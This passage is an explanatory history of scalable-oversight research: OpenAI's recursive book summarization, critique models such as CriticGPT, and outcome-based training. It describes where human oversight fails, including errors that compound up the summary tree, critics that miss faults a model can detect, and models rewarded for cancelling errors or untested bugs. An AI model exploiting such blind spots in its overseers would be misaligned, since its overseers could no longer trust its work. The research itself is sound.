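Here p_new is the probability the model in training gives to summary y, and p_sup is the probability the supervised model gives to it. Wu and colleagues set β to 0.02 in most runs. Suppose training has made every token of a 100-token summary twice as likely. The logarithm is then about 69 and the penalty about 1.4 points. To offset this, the reward model would have to predict that workers would prefer this summary about 80% of the time over one whose probability had not changed.

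Each run covered up to 200,000 tasks. Wu and colleagues then collected new comparisons on the improved model's output and repeated the process. They started every run from the latest supervised model, because the output of models that had already been through reinforcement learning was less varied. One of those models had a strong tendency to begin summaries by saying that a character "reflects".

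### No credit passes between tasks

In reinforcement learning, an episode is a sequence of actions that share a reward. Wu and colleagues made every task in the tree its own episode, even when they ran a group of leaf tasks and the composition task above them in sequence. The reward for a summary depended only on that summary and its input.

Suppose a passage early in a novel mentions a locked drawer, the model leaves it out, and the drawer turns out to contain the will the plot depends on. The omission may hurt the final summary, but it doesn't lower the leaf summary's score, which is based only on the passage. If rewards had passed down the tree, the model might have learned which kinds of detail tend to matter later. But someone would then have had to judge the final summary well enough to reward the leaves for it, and the project existed because such judgements were expensive. Each training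 episode therefore covered a single task, as each label did.

### Starting with the opening pages

Composition tasks are hard to train on because their input is the model's own summaries, which change as the model is trained. Suppose the model learns to combine leaf summaries written by an earlier version. That training also changes the leaf summaries it writes, perhaps making them shorter or adding more names. When the model then summarizes a whole book, it has to combine summaries unlike the ones it was trained on. Another round of training on the new summaries changes the model again.

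Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, a term from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) for any case where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. That paper's main example is a news recommender, which can improve its predictions by learning what readers like or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues were mostly concerned with systems that gain from such changes. In the book model, the shift was a side effect of training in rounds. Its reward gave it no incentive to cause the shift, because a leaf summary earned nothing for making the next task easier.

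The inputs shifted more for passages late in the book, and most near the top of the tree, where they had passed through the model most often. The opening passage's input contains no earlier summaries, so it doesn't depend on the model. Wu and colleagues therefore trained in three phases, starting with the most stable inputs and ending with the least stable.

| Phase | Tasks used for training | Order of tasks in reinforcement learning |
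|---|---|---|
| First leaves | The 10 to 13 passages at the start of each book | One passage after another, each with the model's new summaries as context |
| First subtree | The same passages and the one task that combines them | The passages, then the task that combines their new summaries |
| Full tree | Tasks from anywhere in the book | A composition task chosen at random, after the tasks directly below it |

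The researchers moved to the next phase when the summaries looked good enough, a decision they called ad hoc. The order also saved labour and computation. Labelling the first passage requires no earlier calls to the model, but labelling a task near the top requires summaries of a large part of the book. If those summaries are poor, the worker's time is partly wasted, because workers agreed with each other less when the input was incoherent.

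A model trained on the first subtree, which covers about the first 5% or 6% of an average novel, could also summarize the rest. Composition tasks in the middle of a book have the same form as those at the beginning, which helps explain this result. More training on leaves generally improved ratings at height 1 without new training at that height, although Wu and colleagues did not systematically measure the effect of the shift in inputs.

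In the full-tree phase, the researchers chose a depth at random, then a task at that depth. This made the few tasks near the top a much larger share of training than they are of a real tree. Leaf tasks make up about nine-tenths of the tasks in an average book, but they made up only about a third of those in this phase of reinforcement learning.

### What the labels cost

A worker took about 2.5 minutes to read a leaf passage, four minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Because reading took up most of the time for a single comparison, Wu and colleagues usually asked for three comparisons among three summaries of the same passage. This brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison, against 6.5 minutes for a demonstration. On the leaf tasks, once they had 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, adding comparisons improved the model far more than adding the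 same number of demonstrations.

To save time, workers usually labelled consecutive leaf passages in one session, so they remembered more of the story than the model had in its input and sometimes used that extra context to judge its summaries. Wu and colleagues later listed this among their mistakes. They also regretted making the leaf passages so long, because their reward model worked less well on them than the earlier one had on Reddit posts.

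A demonstration generally took 10 to 15 minutes, as did a set of three comparisons. At 15 minutes each, 52 of these tasks fit into the 13 hours needed to read and summarize a whole book, which gives the estimate of at most 2,000 whole-book summaries in the time needed for 100,000 labels. This estimate is high because it assumes every label takes as long as a demonstration. At about four minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take about as long as reading and summarizing 500 books.

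The fiftyfold saving applies to a project that gets one label from each reading of a book, and it would shrink if each reading produced more. A worker who has finished a novel could write several summaries of it, which would spread the 12 hours of reading over all of them. Wu and colleagues found it hard to get workers to write several distinct summaries of one book, but thought that the approach might save a lot of time if someone organized it well. Getting several comparisons from each reading would be easier, since a worker can compare many pairs of model summaries after reading the book once.

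Free study guides on the internet summarize whole books, but they typically cover only a few hundred well-known titles, too few to supply the missing labels. Even with enough labels, GPT-3 could not have taken in a text some 60 times longer than its context window.

The method also saves more human effort as books get longer. In *summarizing books with human feedback recursive gpt 3*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a commenter writing as a member of the project called this the main point for alignment. The amount of human data the method needs does not grow with the length of the book, or perhaps grows with its logarithm. A person who judges whole books has to read ten times as much when a book is ten times as long. If each level of the recursive method shortens the text by a factor of five to ten, the longer book needs only one or two more levels, and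 the tasks there look much like the ones below.

### Where the method simplified the 2018 proposals

Wu and colleagues described their method as a form of iterated amplification, except that it split the task in a fixed way and began training at the leaves instead of using the entire tree. They also considered it recursive reward modeling if the purpose of the lower summaries is to help a person judge the higher ones.

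The fixed split is the larger simplification. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a model learns to choose subquestions by imitating a person. In the book project, a program did all the splitting, so the model learned to respond but not to decompose.

The commenter on the Alignment Forum gave an example of what this leaves out. Suppose the second chapter includes a character who isn't mentioned in the summary of the first. A person summarizing the second chapter would ask who the character is, and a model that had read the first chapter could answer. The book program doesn't allow such questions, so the model must guess or leave the character unexplained. The commenter expected the method to produce worse summaries than training a model on whole books would, and thought that good summaries would eventually need more flexible splits that allow these questions.

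The project tested less about splitting tasks than the 2018 puzzles did, where a model learned to imitate the program that did the splitting. It left open whether people can split up real tasks and whether a model can learn to do so from them. It did, however, use real text and human judgement instead of puzzles with exact answers. Wu and colleagues wrote that their general techniques could apply to any task, but their splitting rule applies only to summarization, so somebody would first have to find a way to split other tasks.

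The project also fell short of the exhaustive evaluation that Leike and colleagues wanted. The procedure covers every passage of a book, but one worker weighs all the criteria together, helped only by the summaries from the level below. The evaluation isn't divided by aspect, with one helper checking the names, for instance, and another looking for missing events.

Finally, Wu and colleagues kept the tree, which amplification discards after training, so summarizing an average book takes about 224 calls to their model. Training a single model to go straight from book to summary would have required a very large context window. They also expected such a model to save little computation, because most of the computation goes into reading the passages at the bottom of the tree, which any model that reads the whole book has to do.

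The commenter called the project "a first experiment in doing recursive oversight" and thought the team should probably have started with more complicated splits. Using a fixed rule made the experiment easier to interpret, since no model could fail by choosing bad subquestions. But neither the model nor the workers could change the split when a book did not divide neatly by length.

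## What the book summaries achieved and where they failed

Ratings of the separate tasks alone did not show Wu and colleagues how good the finished summaries were, so they paid people to read whole books, which the method was meant to avoid.

"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its models on the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. All were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, and 34 were fiction. Two workers read each book, wrote a summary of it, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. At 13 hours a reading, that came to more than 1,000 hours of work. The workers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

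Wu and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3, one with 175 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. They trained each in three ways: reinforcement learning on the full tree, reinforcement learning on the first subtree only, and supervised training alone. Each trained model wrote three summaries of every book, cutting the text in different places each time.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries, or about six of 120 (three for each of 40 books), received a 6, which according to OpenAI was similar to the average rating of a human summary. Over 15% received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still far worse than the human ones. Changing only where a book was cut into sections also changed the summaries a good deal, so the few best may be partly due to luck.

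Reinforcement learning clearly helped the large model and helped the small one less. These gains appeared even though Wu and colleagues gave the supervised models an advantage by trying three levels of randomness for them on the test books and reporting the best result.

The readers' most frequent and serious complaint was that the model confused characters. One summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* received a 2. In its first paragraph, a girl called Mo dies in a crash, but in its last she is at a wedding, sending a boy over to dance with her mother. In the novel, Mo survives the crash. Her best friend Finn, the narrator, dies in it and watches the survivors as a ghost. The model probably merged the two girls.

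Readers also found that the model picked out unimportant details and gave too much weight to the early parts of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model handled flashbacks and changes of scene poorly, and many summaries read like lists of events. The six nonfiction books were all among the 11 whose summaries had the highest average ratings, which fits the researchers' expectation that fiction would be hardest.

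Some mistakes came from what GPT-3 had learned in pretraining. Its summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel included characters who appear only in the original trilogy. When the researchers gave the model a *Harry Potter* book with many of the characters renamed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

### Two public benchmarks

Wu and colleagues also tested their models on BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries. On ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, the large model trained on the first subtree scored 43.2 and the one trained on the full tree scored 41.5, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier model. A program that used the reference to pick sentences from the book scored 46.6. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, both large models scored about 0.18 and the best earlier model scored 0.06.

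These were the best results on BookSum at the time, but they do not test the complete method. The final summaries were much shorter than the reference summaries, so Wu and colleagues joined the summaries from one level below and submitted those instead. They also could not rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of the BookSum material in training.

The other benchmark, NarrativeQA, consists of questions about books and film scripts. A separate, smaller model answered them from the summaries, without access to the original text. The best score on ROUGE-L, a related measure of overlap with the correct answer, was 21.6. An earlier system that searched the text for relevant passages had scored 32.0. OpenAI amended its claim of state-of-the-art results after learning of earlier work with better results, and now calls its results competitive. The original claim remains in the paper's abstract, although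 the paper's table of results includes the better system.

The benchmark was a poor test of reading for GPT-3. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-3 answer the questions without a summary, it matched or beat every published system on most measures, presumably by answering from memory.

### More feedback higher in the tree did not help

The most important result for oversight is that large models trained with human feedback on only the first subtree summarized whole books about as well as models trained on tasks from the full tree. The last large model trained on the full tree had more data than the one before it but was noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues had already seen the decline in ratings of individual tasks, and before the whole-book test they had committed to using the earlier model for their other results.

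Without decomposition, people would have to read the book to give feedback on summaries near the top of the tree. In this project, feedback at that level produced no measurable gain. Training on the start of a book did carry over to the rest, which is useful and takes less work, but this depends on the tasks being so alike, and it is weak evidence that people can supervise the upper levels by reading summaries. Better feedback at those levels also seemed to be needed. Wu and colleagues thought that more reinforcement learning on the final task could in theory make the summaries read less like lists, but they had found such training hard to get right.

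In Appendix G of the paper, they suggest that the problem may have been the training settings of the large models, which they had done little to tune because each run took so much computation. This explanation is plausible, but they offer no evidence for or against it.

A better-supported explanation is that the input summaries get worse towards the top, so labels collected there too early would be noisy. That could explain why the extra labels added so little, but it does not readily explain why the model became worse.

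Wu and colleagues also suspected the mix of tasks, because full-tree training gave a smaller share to the leaf tasks, which may matter most. The best full-tree model was worse than the best first-subtree model at the lower levels and better at the higher ones, and overall the two did about equally well. But the later, failed model had lower ratings at every height, so they considered this explanation somewhat unlikely. It could still be right if the failed model was better at combining summaries and only looked worse because the leaf summaries it had to combine had changed.

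They first guessed that either the supervised model or the reward model had deteriorated. Neither had become significantly worse on lower-level tasks, so they thought the problem was mainly elsewhere in the reinforcement learning, though the reward model could still have misjudged the new kinds of summary that appeared during training. They had no good hypothesis for the decline and could not rule out a bug in the code or chance variation between runs.

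Many possible causes of the failure have not been ruled out, so it is weak evidence about whether recursive feedback can work in general. Still, the project did not show that feedback works at the upper levels.

### Judging a summary against other summaries

The rule that workers judge each summary only against its direct input had a weakness that better training would not have removed.

Suppose Tom puts on his sister Anna's red coat in an early chapter, and a clerk later sees someone in the coat leaving with the cash box. The model identifies Anna as the thief. Much later, Tom confesses and goes to prison, and the model reports this correctly.

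| Height | What the judge can see | Summary | The judge's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The page with the red coat | Anna steals the cash box. | Wrong, if the judge reads closely |
| 0 | The page with the confession | Tom confesses to the theft and goes to prison. | Accurate |
| 1 | The two summaries above | Anna steals the cash box, and Tom takes the blame and goes to prison. | Accurate and coherent |
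| 2 | The summary from height 1, and others | A loyal brother goes to prison for his sister's crime. | Accurate, and good on the larger theme |

A judge at the bottom level could catch the error, but people label only a small share of the passages. The judges higher up do their job properly and still approve a false story. The false story is also better than the two leaf summaries, in which the theft and the confession don't fit together. If a model somehow wrote that Tom stole the cash box, the judge at height 1 would have to mark this as inaccurate, and her choice would become training data for the reward model.

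A reader could follow the tree of summaries back to the page with the red coat, but would do so only if they already doubted the final summary.

Wu and colleagues saw the accumulated effect of such errors in the ratings. Workers rated summaries of whole books significantly lower than summaries at any level that they judged as separate tasks. Part of this is handoff loss, the drop in reliability when one call passes its results to the next as a summary. If each of the four levels in an average book preserves a given fact 95% of the time, independently of the others, the fact reaches the final summary intact about 81% of the time, even though judges at every level would see a model that was 95% reliable. A developer with only the task ratings would therefore overestimate the quality of the final summaries. This project found the gap because it paid people to read the whole books.

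### The version they did not build

Wu and colleagues would have preferred that the worker judge each summary against the corresponding part of the book, using the lower-level summaries to help and looking up the original text when she needed it. Her rating of the final summary would then measure what the developer wanted to know. They thought this might reduce the accumulated errors, especially if the model could also answer her questions about the text.

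They did not build it, because GPT-3's context window was too short and because it would have complicated the software and made the workers' task somewhat harder. The window's length matters even if only the worker consults the book, because the reward model has to learn to predict her choices. If she rejects a summary because of a page that does not fit in the window, the reward model lacks the information that explains her choice.

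Access to the book also helps only when a judge uses it. Wu and colleagues had in mind that judges would consult it when their inputs were contradictory or confusing. A judge who reads that Anna stole the cash box and that Tom confessed might go back and check, but a judge at the next level, who reads that a loyal brother took the blame, has no obvious reason to. To catch the error there, the developer would have to require checks against the book even when a summary seems sound, which would bring back some of the reading that the method saves.

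Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, later tried something similar for the model instead of the judge. They note that repeated merging can amplify a model's false statements. Their program therefore gave the merging model passages from the source along with the summaries. In one variant, it selected key sentences from each part of the text. They checked summaries of one novel by hand, claim by claim:

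| What the model merged | Correct claims | Claims that contradict the book | Claims absent from the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Summaries and key sentences | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Key sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

This supports the idea that access to the source limits the damage, though one novel is a very small sample. Automatic comparisons with expert summaries of 194 books gave the same order, but adding the sentences helped less. The bottom row also shows that quotations could not replace the outline the summaries supplied. Sentences taken from the book can dwell on a single event, which leaves less room for others, and they may be hard to follow when joined together. These experiments had no human judges, so they do not show how much access to the source would have improved the workers' ratings.

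### What the splitting left out

The red coat example begins with a careless reading, but a model can also go wrong because the passage lacks the information it needs. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance. The model had only the passage and some earlier summaries, and it wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage".

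A worker reading the same passage might well have made the same guess. The mistake is likely to remain in higher-level summaries because it makes the event seem more important. A summary of several chapters can leave out an invitation to dance, but a judge checking for missing events would want it to include a marriage proposal.

Information can also disappear without anyone making a mistake. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which small details build up a sense of love or resentment. Suppose 30 of the 200 passages each contain one such detail, perhaps a pause before an answer or a letter left unopened. The instructions penalized trivial details, so a good summary of each passage leaves them out. The theme is then missing from all 200 summaries and every summary built from them. The person judging the final summary cannot notice the omission because her input contains no trace of it.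 Marking the leaf summaries more strictly would only have removed more of the details.

A system that chose its own subquestions, as the 2018 proposals intended, might deal with "their hand" by asking where the scene takes place. Wu and colleagues thought that learning how to split a task would solve some of these problems, but perhaps not the problem of a theme spread thinly through a book. A person or model has to suspect that resentment matters in the book before looking for signs of it in each passage.

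One of the researchers' smaller experiments suggests that a model keeps more of the needed information when it knows the question in advance. They took 100 questions from NarrativeQA and reran the whole tree for each one, with the question included in every prompt. At each step, the model was to answer the question or, if it couldn't, summarize whatever was relevant. By their own count, the final output answered 29 questions correctly and another eight partly or by inference. With ordinary summaries, the figures were ten and 12. The passages and the splits were similar in both cases, so much of the missing information had been in the text, and the model had dropped it because nothing marked it as relevant. Rerunning the tree for each question takes a lot of compute, and it works only for someone who already knows what to ask.

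### Which failures a longer window would cure

A longer context window helps most with the "their hand" example, where the model needed the surrounding chapter. A window several times the size of GPT-3's would probably have held both the chapter and the summary. With a longer window, the book would also need fewer levels of summary, so there would be fewer chances to pass on an error.

The model needs all or most of the book in its context window to catch the thinly spread theme, or an early detail whose importance becomes clear only at the end. Even then, it may not connect the details. A longer window would help less with characters the model brings in from other books, because it knew about them before it read the text.

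The problem of judging against summaries is different, because the person is limited by her reading time. A longer window would still have removed one reason for not letting workers consult the source, since the reward model could then have read the pages they relied on. The cause of the failed full-tree training is unknown, so no one can say whether a longer window would have helped. It would have reduced the number of upper levels, but if the cause was a bug in the reinforcement learning code, training on a shorter tree could have failed too.

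A single model that went straight from book to summary would need a very large context window. Wu and colleagues also expected it to be much harder to train than a model that did the separate tasks, because it would have to work out which parts of an extremely long text explained the feedback. If a reader rates a summary of a novel 3 out of 7, the model has to use that one number to find its mistake somewhere in more than 100,000 words, whereas a rating of a leaf summary concerns a page or two. Wu and colleagues believed that simple methods would probably have failed, and they left the attempt to future work.

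## What developers trained on instead, from 2022

OpenAI does not appear to have published a follow-up to the book project. Within nine months, some of the same researchers were training models to criticize other models' answers. Meanwhile, OpenAI trained the models it offered to customers with ordinary human feedback.

### A test for use in production

Recursive decomposition would count as used in production if a released model were trained on judgements that people or models made using the answers to smaller tasks. The best evidence would be a document in which the developer says so. A product that summarizes a long file in pieces does not count, because nobody's judgement of the pieces trains the model. The book model does not count either, because OpenAI built it for research, and Wu and colleagues advised against deploying it where summaries have to be highly accurate.

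InstructGPT, the family of models based on GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to customers in 2022, is the obvious place to look for such use. Five of the book paper's seven authors, including Wu and Leike, also worked on *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced these models in March. In August, Leike, Wu and John Schulman set out OpenAI's plans in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), calling reinforcement learning from human feedback "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models today". InstructGPT had taken about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, and people preferred its output to that of a pretrained model 100 times larger.

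Recursive reward modeling, debate and iterated amplification were proposed for work that people could not judge unaided. According to OpenAI, though, most tasks that customers brought to its API "aren't very hard for humans to supervise".

The closest thing to a positive case is from June 2024, when OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* that it was "beginning the work" of adding models that write critiques to the process people use to label its training data. This was a statement of intent, and OpenAI named no released model. Even if OpenAI carried out the plan, its labelers would have been judging complete answers with a critic's help, which is scalable oversight without task decomposition.

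For the most recent models, the best available evidence is the finding in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that no leading developer had documented using scalable oversight methods, which include decomposition, in production by 2026. Developers may still have used decomposition without documenting it, because they don't have to explain what their labelers see. A developer could have labelers judge a long answer one claim at a time and write only "human feedback" in its technical report. The evidence is stronger for 2022, because OpenAI named the technique it was using and explained why people could still supervise most of the work.

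### The book project a year later

In its August 2022 statement, OpenAI still listed the book project first among the examples of its main research direction, which was based on recursive reward modeling. It explained that people who do not know a book take a long time to judge a summary of it, but that the model can help them by writing chapter summaries.

This statement describes the aim better than it describes the experiment, in which workers read the lower-level summaries instead of the book. It also leaves out the disappointing results of training on the full tree.

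The other examples show that splitting tasks was only one kind of help OpenAI had in mind. One model browsed the web and supplied quotations and links so that people could check its factual claims. Another wrote critical comments on its own answers. OpenAI had already described its general approach as using other models to help human evaluators when it announced the book project in September 2021, and had promised to research better ways of doing so. The researchers were still following this approach when they moved from chapter summaries to critiques.

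### How a critique helps

A critique is a comment that points out a particular fault in an answer. A person judging an answer without help has to find its faults and then confirm that they are real. Finding them usually takes longer, and a critic does much of that searching.

In the earlier example of the stolen cash box, a critic that had read the whole story could comment that the summary calls Anna the thief, although Tom was wearing her coat. The judge then has two pages to check. Nobody has to divide the story in advance, because the fault determines where the judge looks. A critic can do the same for an essay or a computer program, whereas the rule for splitting books works only for summaries. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, assumed only that a task has a question and an answer.

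In exchange, the judge gives up some coverage. A tree of summaries includes every passage of the book, but when a critic has no comment on a chapter, the judge cannot tell whether the chapter is fine or the critic missed something. The critic also has to read the text that reveals the fault. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and tested them with people on texts of up to 3,840, so such a critic could not have read a novel in one call to find out who was wearing the coat. In 2022, critiques worked for more kinds of task than the book method did, but only for short texts.

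### What the first critics achieved

Saunders and colleagues, who included Wu, Ouyang and Leike from the book project, asked labelers to find faults in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, a model described the setting as a medieval kingdom but omitted that the kingdom was in the video game *Minecraft*.

Some labelers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by a model. The researchers told both groups to read only as much of the text as they needed. Some summaries came from the model, and some from people. For a third set, a person wrote each summary with a deliberate fault that was hard to spot, and later checked whether the labelers had found it.

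| | Working alone | With eight critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which labelers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted faults found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Across all three kinds of summary, labelers with help found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. The planted faults are the most convincing test because the researchers knew those summaries were flawed. The help did not make labelers much more likely to accept bad criticism (last row). Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted faults, and most of the additional faults they found across the experiment were minor.

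The task was also not very hard, taking people at most about ten minutes, so the experiment could not show how well critiques work when a person cannot judge the answer alone. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that help is not always easier to judge than the original work. For example, asking how to solve climate change leads to difficult economic questions, which can lead back to predictions about the effects of climate change. This is equally a problem for decomposition, which assumes that subquestions are easier than the question they came from.

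Another difficulty with critics is that a model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this, the researchers compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two answers. The first relied on the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a fault. In the second, people rated the seriousness of the faults its critiques pointed out, and the answer with less serious faults was chosen. For summaries, the first method chose better answers, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models. A judge who relies on critiques may therefore miss faults that the model can detect.

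The book project trained a model on people's judgements. Saunders and colleagues measured how critiques changed such judgements, but left training a model on them as a next step.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to real data from ChatGPT. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that commented on specific lines of code. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function meant to open files only inside one safe directory. The function checked whether the file's path began with the directory's name. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around this check by giving another directory a name that began the same way.

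A judge who cannot find the bugs in a program cannot tell which critique of it is best. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. Each contractor then compared several critiques of the code they had altered, knowing which bugs the critiques should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train a new critic with reinforcement learning, much as ChatGPT is trained.

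CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors came from the pool that labelled data for ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience in the programming language, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, according to the paper's abstract. OpenAI's announcement gives the same figure for CriticGPT's critiques compared with ChatGPT's, so it is unclear which comparison the figure belongs to. According to the announcement, critiques by a person working with CriticGPT beat those by a person alone more than 60% of the time.

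McAleese and colleagues ran the critic, which had been trained mainly on code, on training data that a labeler had called "flawless". Most of these answers contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, they showed its critique to another person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second labelers reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% as poorly. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of critiques, because only the 24% figure is limited to answers the critic had flagged. Still, the critic found serious faults that ordinary labeling had missed.

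Critics also invent faults. The longer the critique, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but contain more false alarms. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect separate labels at several settings and train a model on each set, which would have cost too much.

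For the same reason, the researchers did not test whether a model trained with the critic's help would write better code. They assumed it would if labelers caught more bugs, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent errors into the labels. CriticGPT also worked on short pieces of code, without other files to consult. OpenAI noted that some real mistakes are spread across many parts of an answer, which the critic was not designed to handle. It also noted that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge an extremely complex answer.

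### Outcomes that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the model's work, so nobody has to judge it. A mathematics problem may have a known answer, and a programmer can write tests that correct code must pass. The developer has the model attempt the task and gives it a reward of 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 42. Each attempt is 30 pages of reasoning, and two of them end with 42. Training makes the reasoning in those two more likely and the reasoning in the other six less likely. The checking program reads only the last line, so checking 30 pages takes no more work than checking one. A person has to supply the answer or write the tests only once, and the developer can then use them to check millions of attempts.

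Saunders and colleagues used several tasks of this kind to study critics without human labels. In one, a model gets a long list of conditions, such as "a is true or b is false or c is true", and must choose values that satisfy all of them. Finding the values can be very hard, but a program can check them against each condition in turn.

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Training on checkable outcomes, a pure form of outcome supervision, then became one of the main ways developers improved their models. Reppert and colleagues at Ought had predicted in 2023 that this kind of training would become dominant unless developers had better tools for judging the steps that lead to an outcome.

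The approach has two gaps. A model gets the full reward even if it reaches 42 through two errors that cancel out, or writes a program with a bug that none of the tests covers. Many tasks, such as summarizing a novel, also have no result that a program can check. A developer could still measure something like how many of the summary's words relate to the topic, but Wu and colleagues had warned that such measures are usually further from what people want and that training on them can have unintended effects.

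Some developers also replaced human labelers with a strong language model that compares answers. This saves labour on tasks without a checkable result, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the model's comparisons.

### Why the splitting stopped

Wu, Leike and Christiano do not seem to have explained publicly why the work on decomposition stopped, so any account of the causes has to be inferred from the dates and from what the papers report. The reasons products never used the method may also differ from the reasons researchers moved on.

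Developers probably didn't use decomposition for products in 2022 because the work was short and easy enough for labelers to read a typical answer and judge it. A tree of subtasks would have added cost and removed context for little benefit. OpenAI came close to saying this in its remark about its customers' tasks. This doesn't explain what the researchers did, because they were looking for methods that would work on harder tasks. It also became less true over time. By 2024, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's mistakes had become subtle enough for its labelers to miss, but it gave them a critic rather than break up the tasks.

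The researchers' move to critiques fits the dates best, since the critique paper appeared in June 2022, nine months after the book paper. A critic also needs no rule for splitting the task. But Saunders and colleagues did not compare critiques with any other kind of help, so no experiment had shown that splitting was worse. They also listed answering questions about whole books among the harder tasks that researchers might try next, so they still regarded long texts as a suitable problem.

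The weak results of training on the full tree may have helped push the team to try something else, but the documents contain no direct evidence of this. The project member who commented on the Alignment Forum concluded instead that the team should have begun with more complicated splits, and OpenAI was still presenting the project as an example of its main direction a year later.

Cost supports the same conclusion but doesn't prove it. At the speeds Wu and colleagues reported, 100,000 labels would take about 3,000 hours if all were comparisons of leaf summaries, and 25,000 hours if all were 15-minute demonstrations. The resulting model only summarized books. With about 20,000 hours, OpenAI produced InstructGPT, which it could sell for a wide range of tasks. But Saunders and colleagues listed the need for large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training among the limitations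 of their critique method, and OpenAI continued with it anyway.

Staff changes came too late to be a main cause of the turn to critiques. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) introduced Leike as having worked on recursive reward modeling at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in early 2021, where he now co-led a new team for aligning highly capable systems. In a series of posts that includes *Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*, Leike argued for recursive reward modeling as part of the approach he was then most excited about. He had left OpenAI by the time the CriticGPT paper appeared in mid-2024, but the turn to critiques was already two years old. Christiano, who had proposed amplification and managed the book team with Leike, did not co-write the 2022 critique paper. His absence could have mattered, but Wu, Ouyang and Leike could have continued the work on splitting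 tasks without him if they had wanted to.

Checkable outcomes also came too late to explain why OpenAI set decomposition aside in 2022, since they became central to training about three years after the book project. They can help explain why no developer had much reason to return to decomposition later. From 2024, developers could improve models on long and difficult problems without anyone reading the work, as long as a program could check the result.

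Longer context windows were not the first cause either, for the same reason. OpenAI trained its first critics, published in June 2022, on texts no longer than GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens and tested them on texts less than twice that length. InstructGPT was already available to customers. OpenAI had therefore turned to other methods while its models could still read only a few pages at a time. If anything, the short window had held decomposition back, since it was one reason workers could not judge summaries against the book.

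Context windows that hold a whole book may nevertheless have helped keep developers from returning to the method. They remove the practical need to cut up the text, and they let a critic search all of it for faults. That doesn't settle whether oversight in pieces is still needed. In *summarizing books with human feedback recursive gpt 3*, the commenter from the project suggested that applying a model with a 2,000-token window to books had more to do with capability than with alignment. The commenter thought that, for alignment, researchers would want to practise overseeing the longest input a model can handle. By that standard, a larger window gives the judge more to oversee.

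## How much one model can take in at one reading

GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens held only a small part of any novel Wu and colleagues had it summarize. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) count about 1.33 tokens per English word, so a 100,000-word novel is about 133,000 tokens, 65 times that window. By 2026, several developers sold models that could read such a book in one call instead of the 224 calls in the decomposition tree.

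| Announced | Model | Context window, in tokens | Average novels it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | 1/65 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, larger version | 32,768 | 1/4 |
| May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 | 3/4 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, limited preview | 1,000,000 | 7.5 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | about 1,048,000 | 7.9 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, full window for all customers | 1,000,000 | 7.5 |
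| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 7.9 |

Context windows grew about 500-fold in four years. They have stayed near a million tokens since early 2024, although a few models accept two million. Most of the progress since then has been in price and in how well models use what they read.

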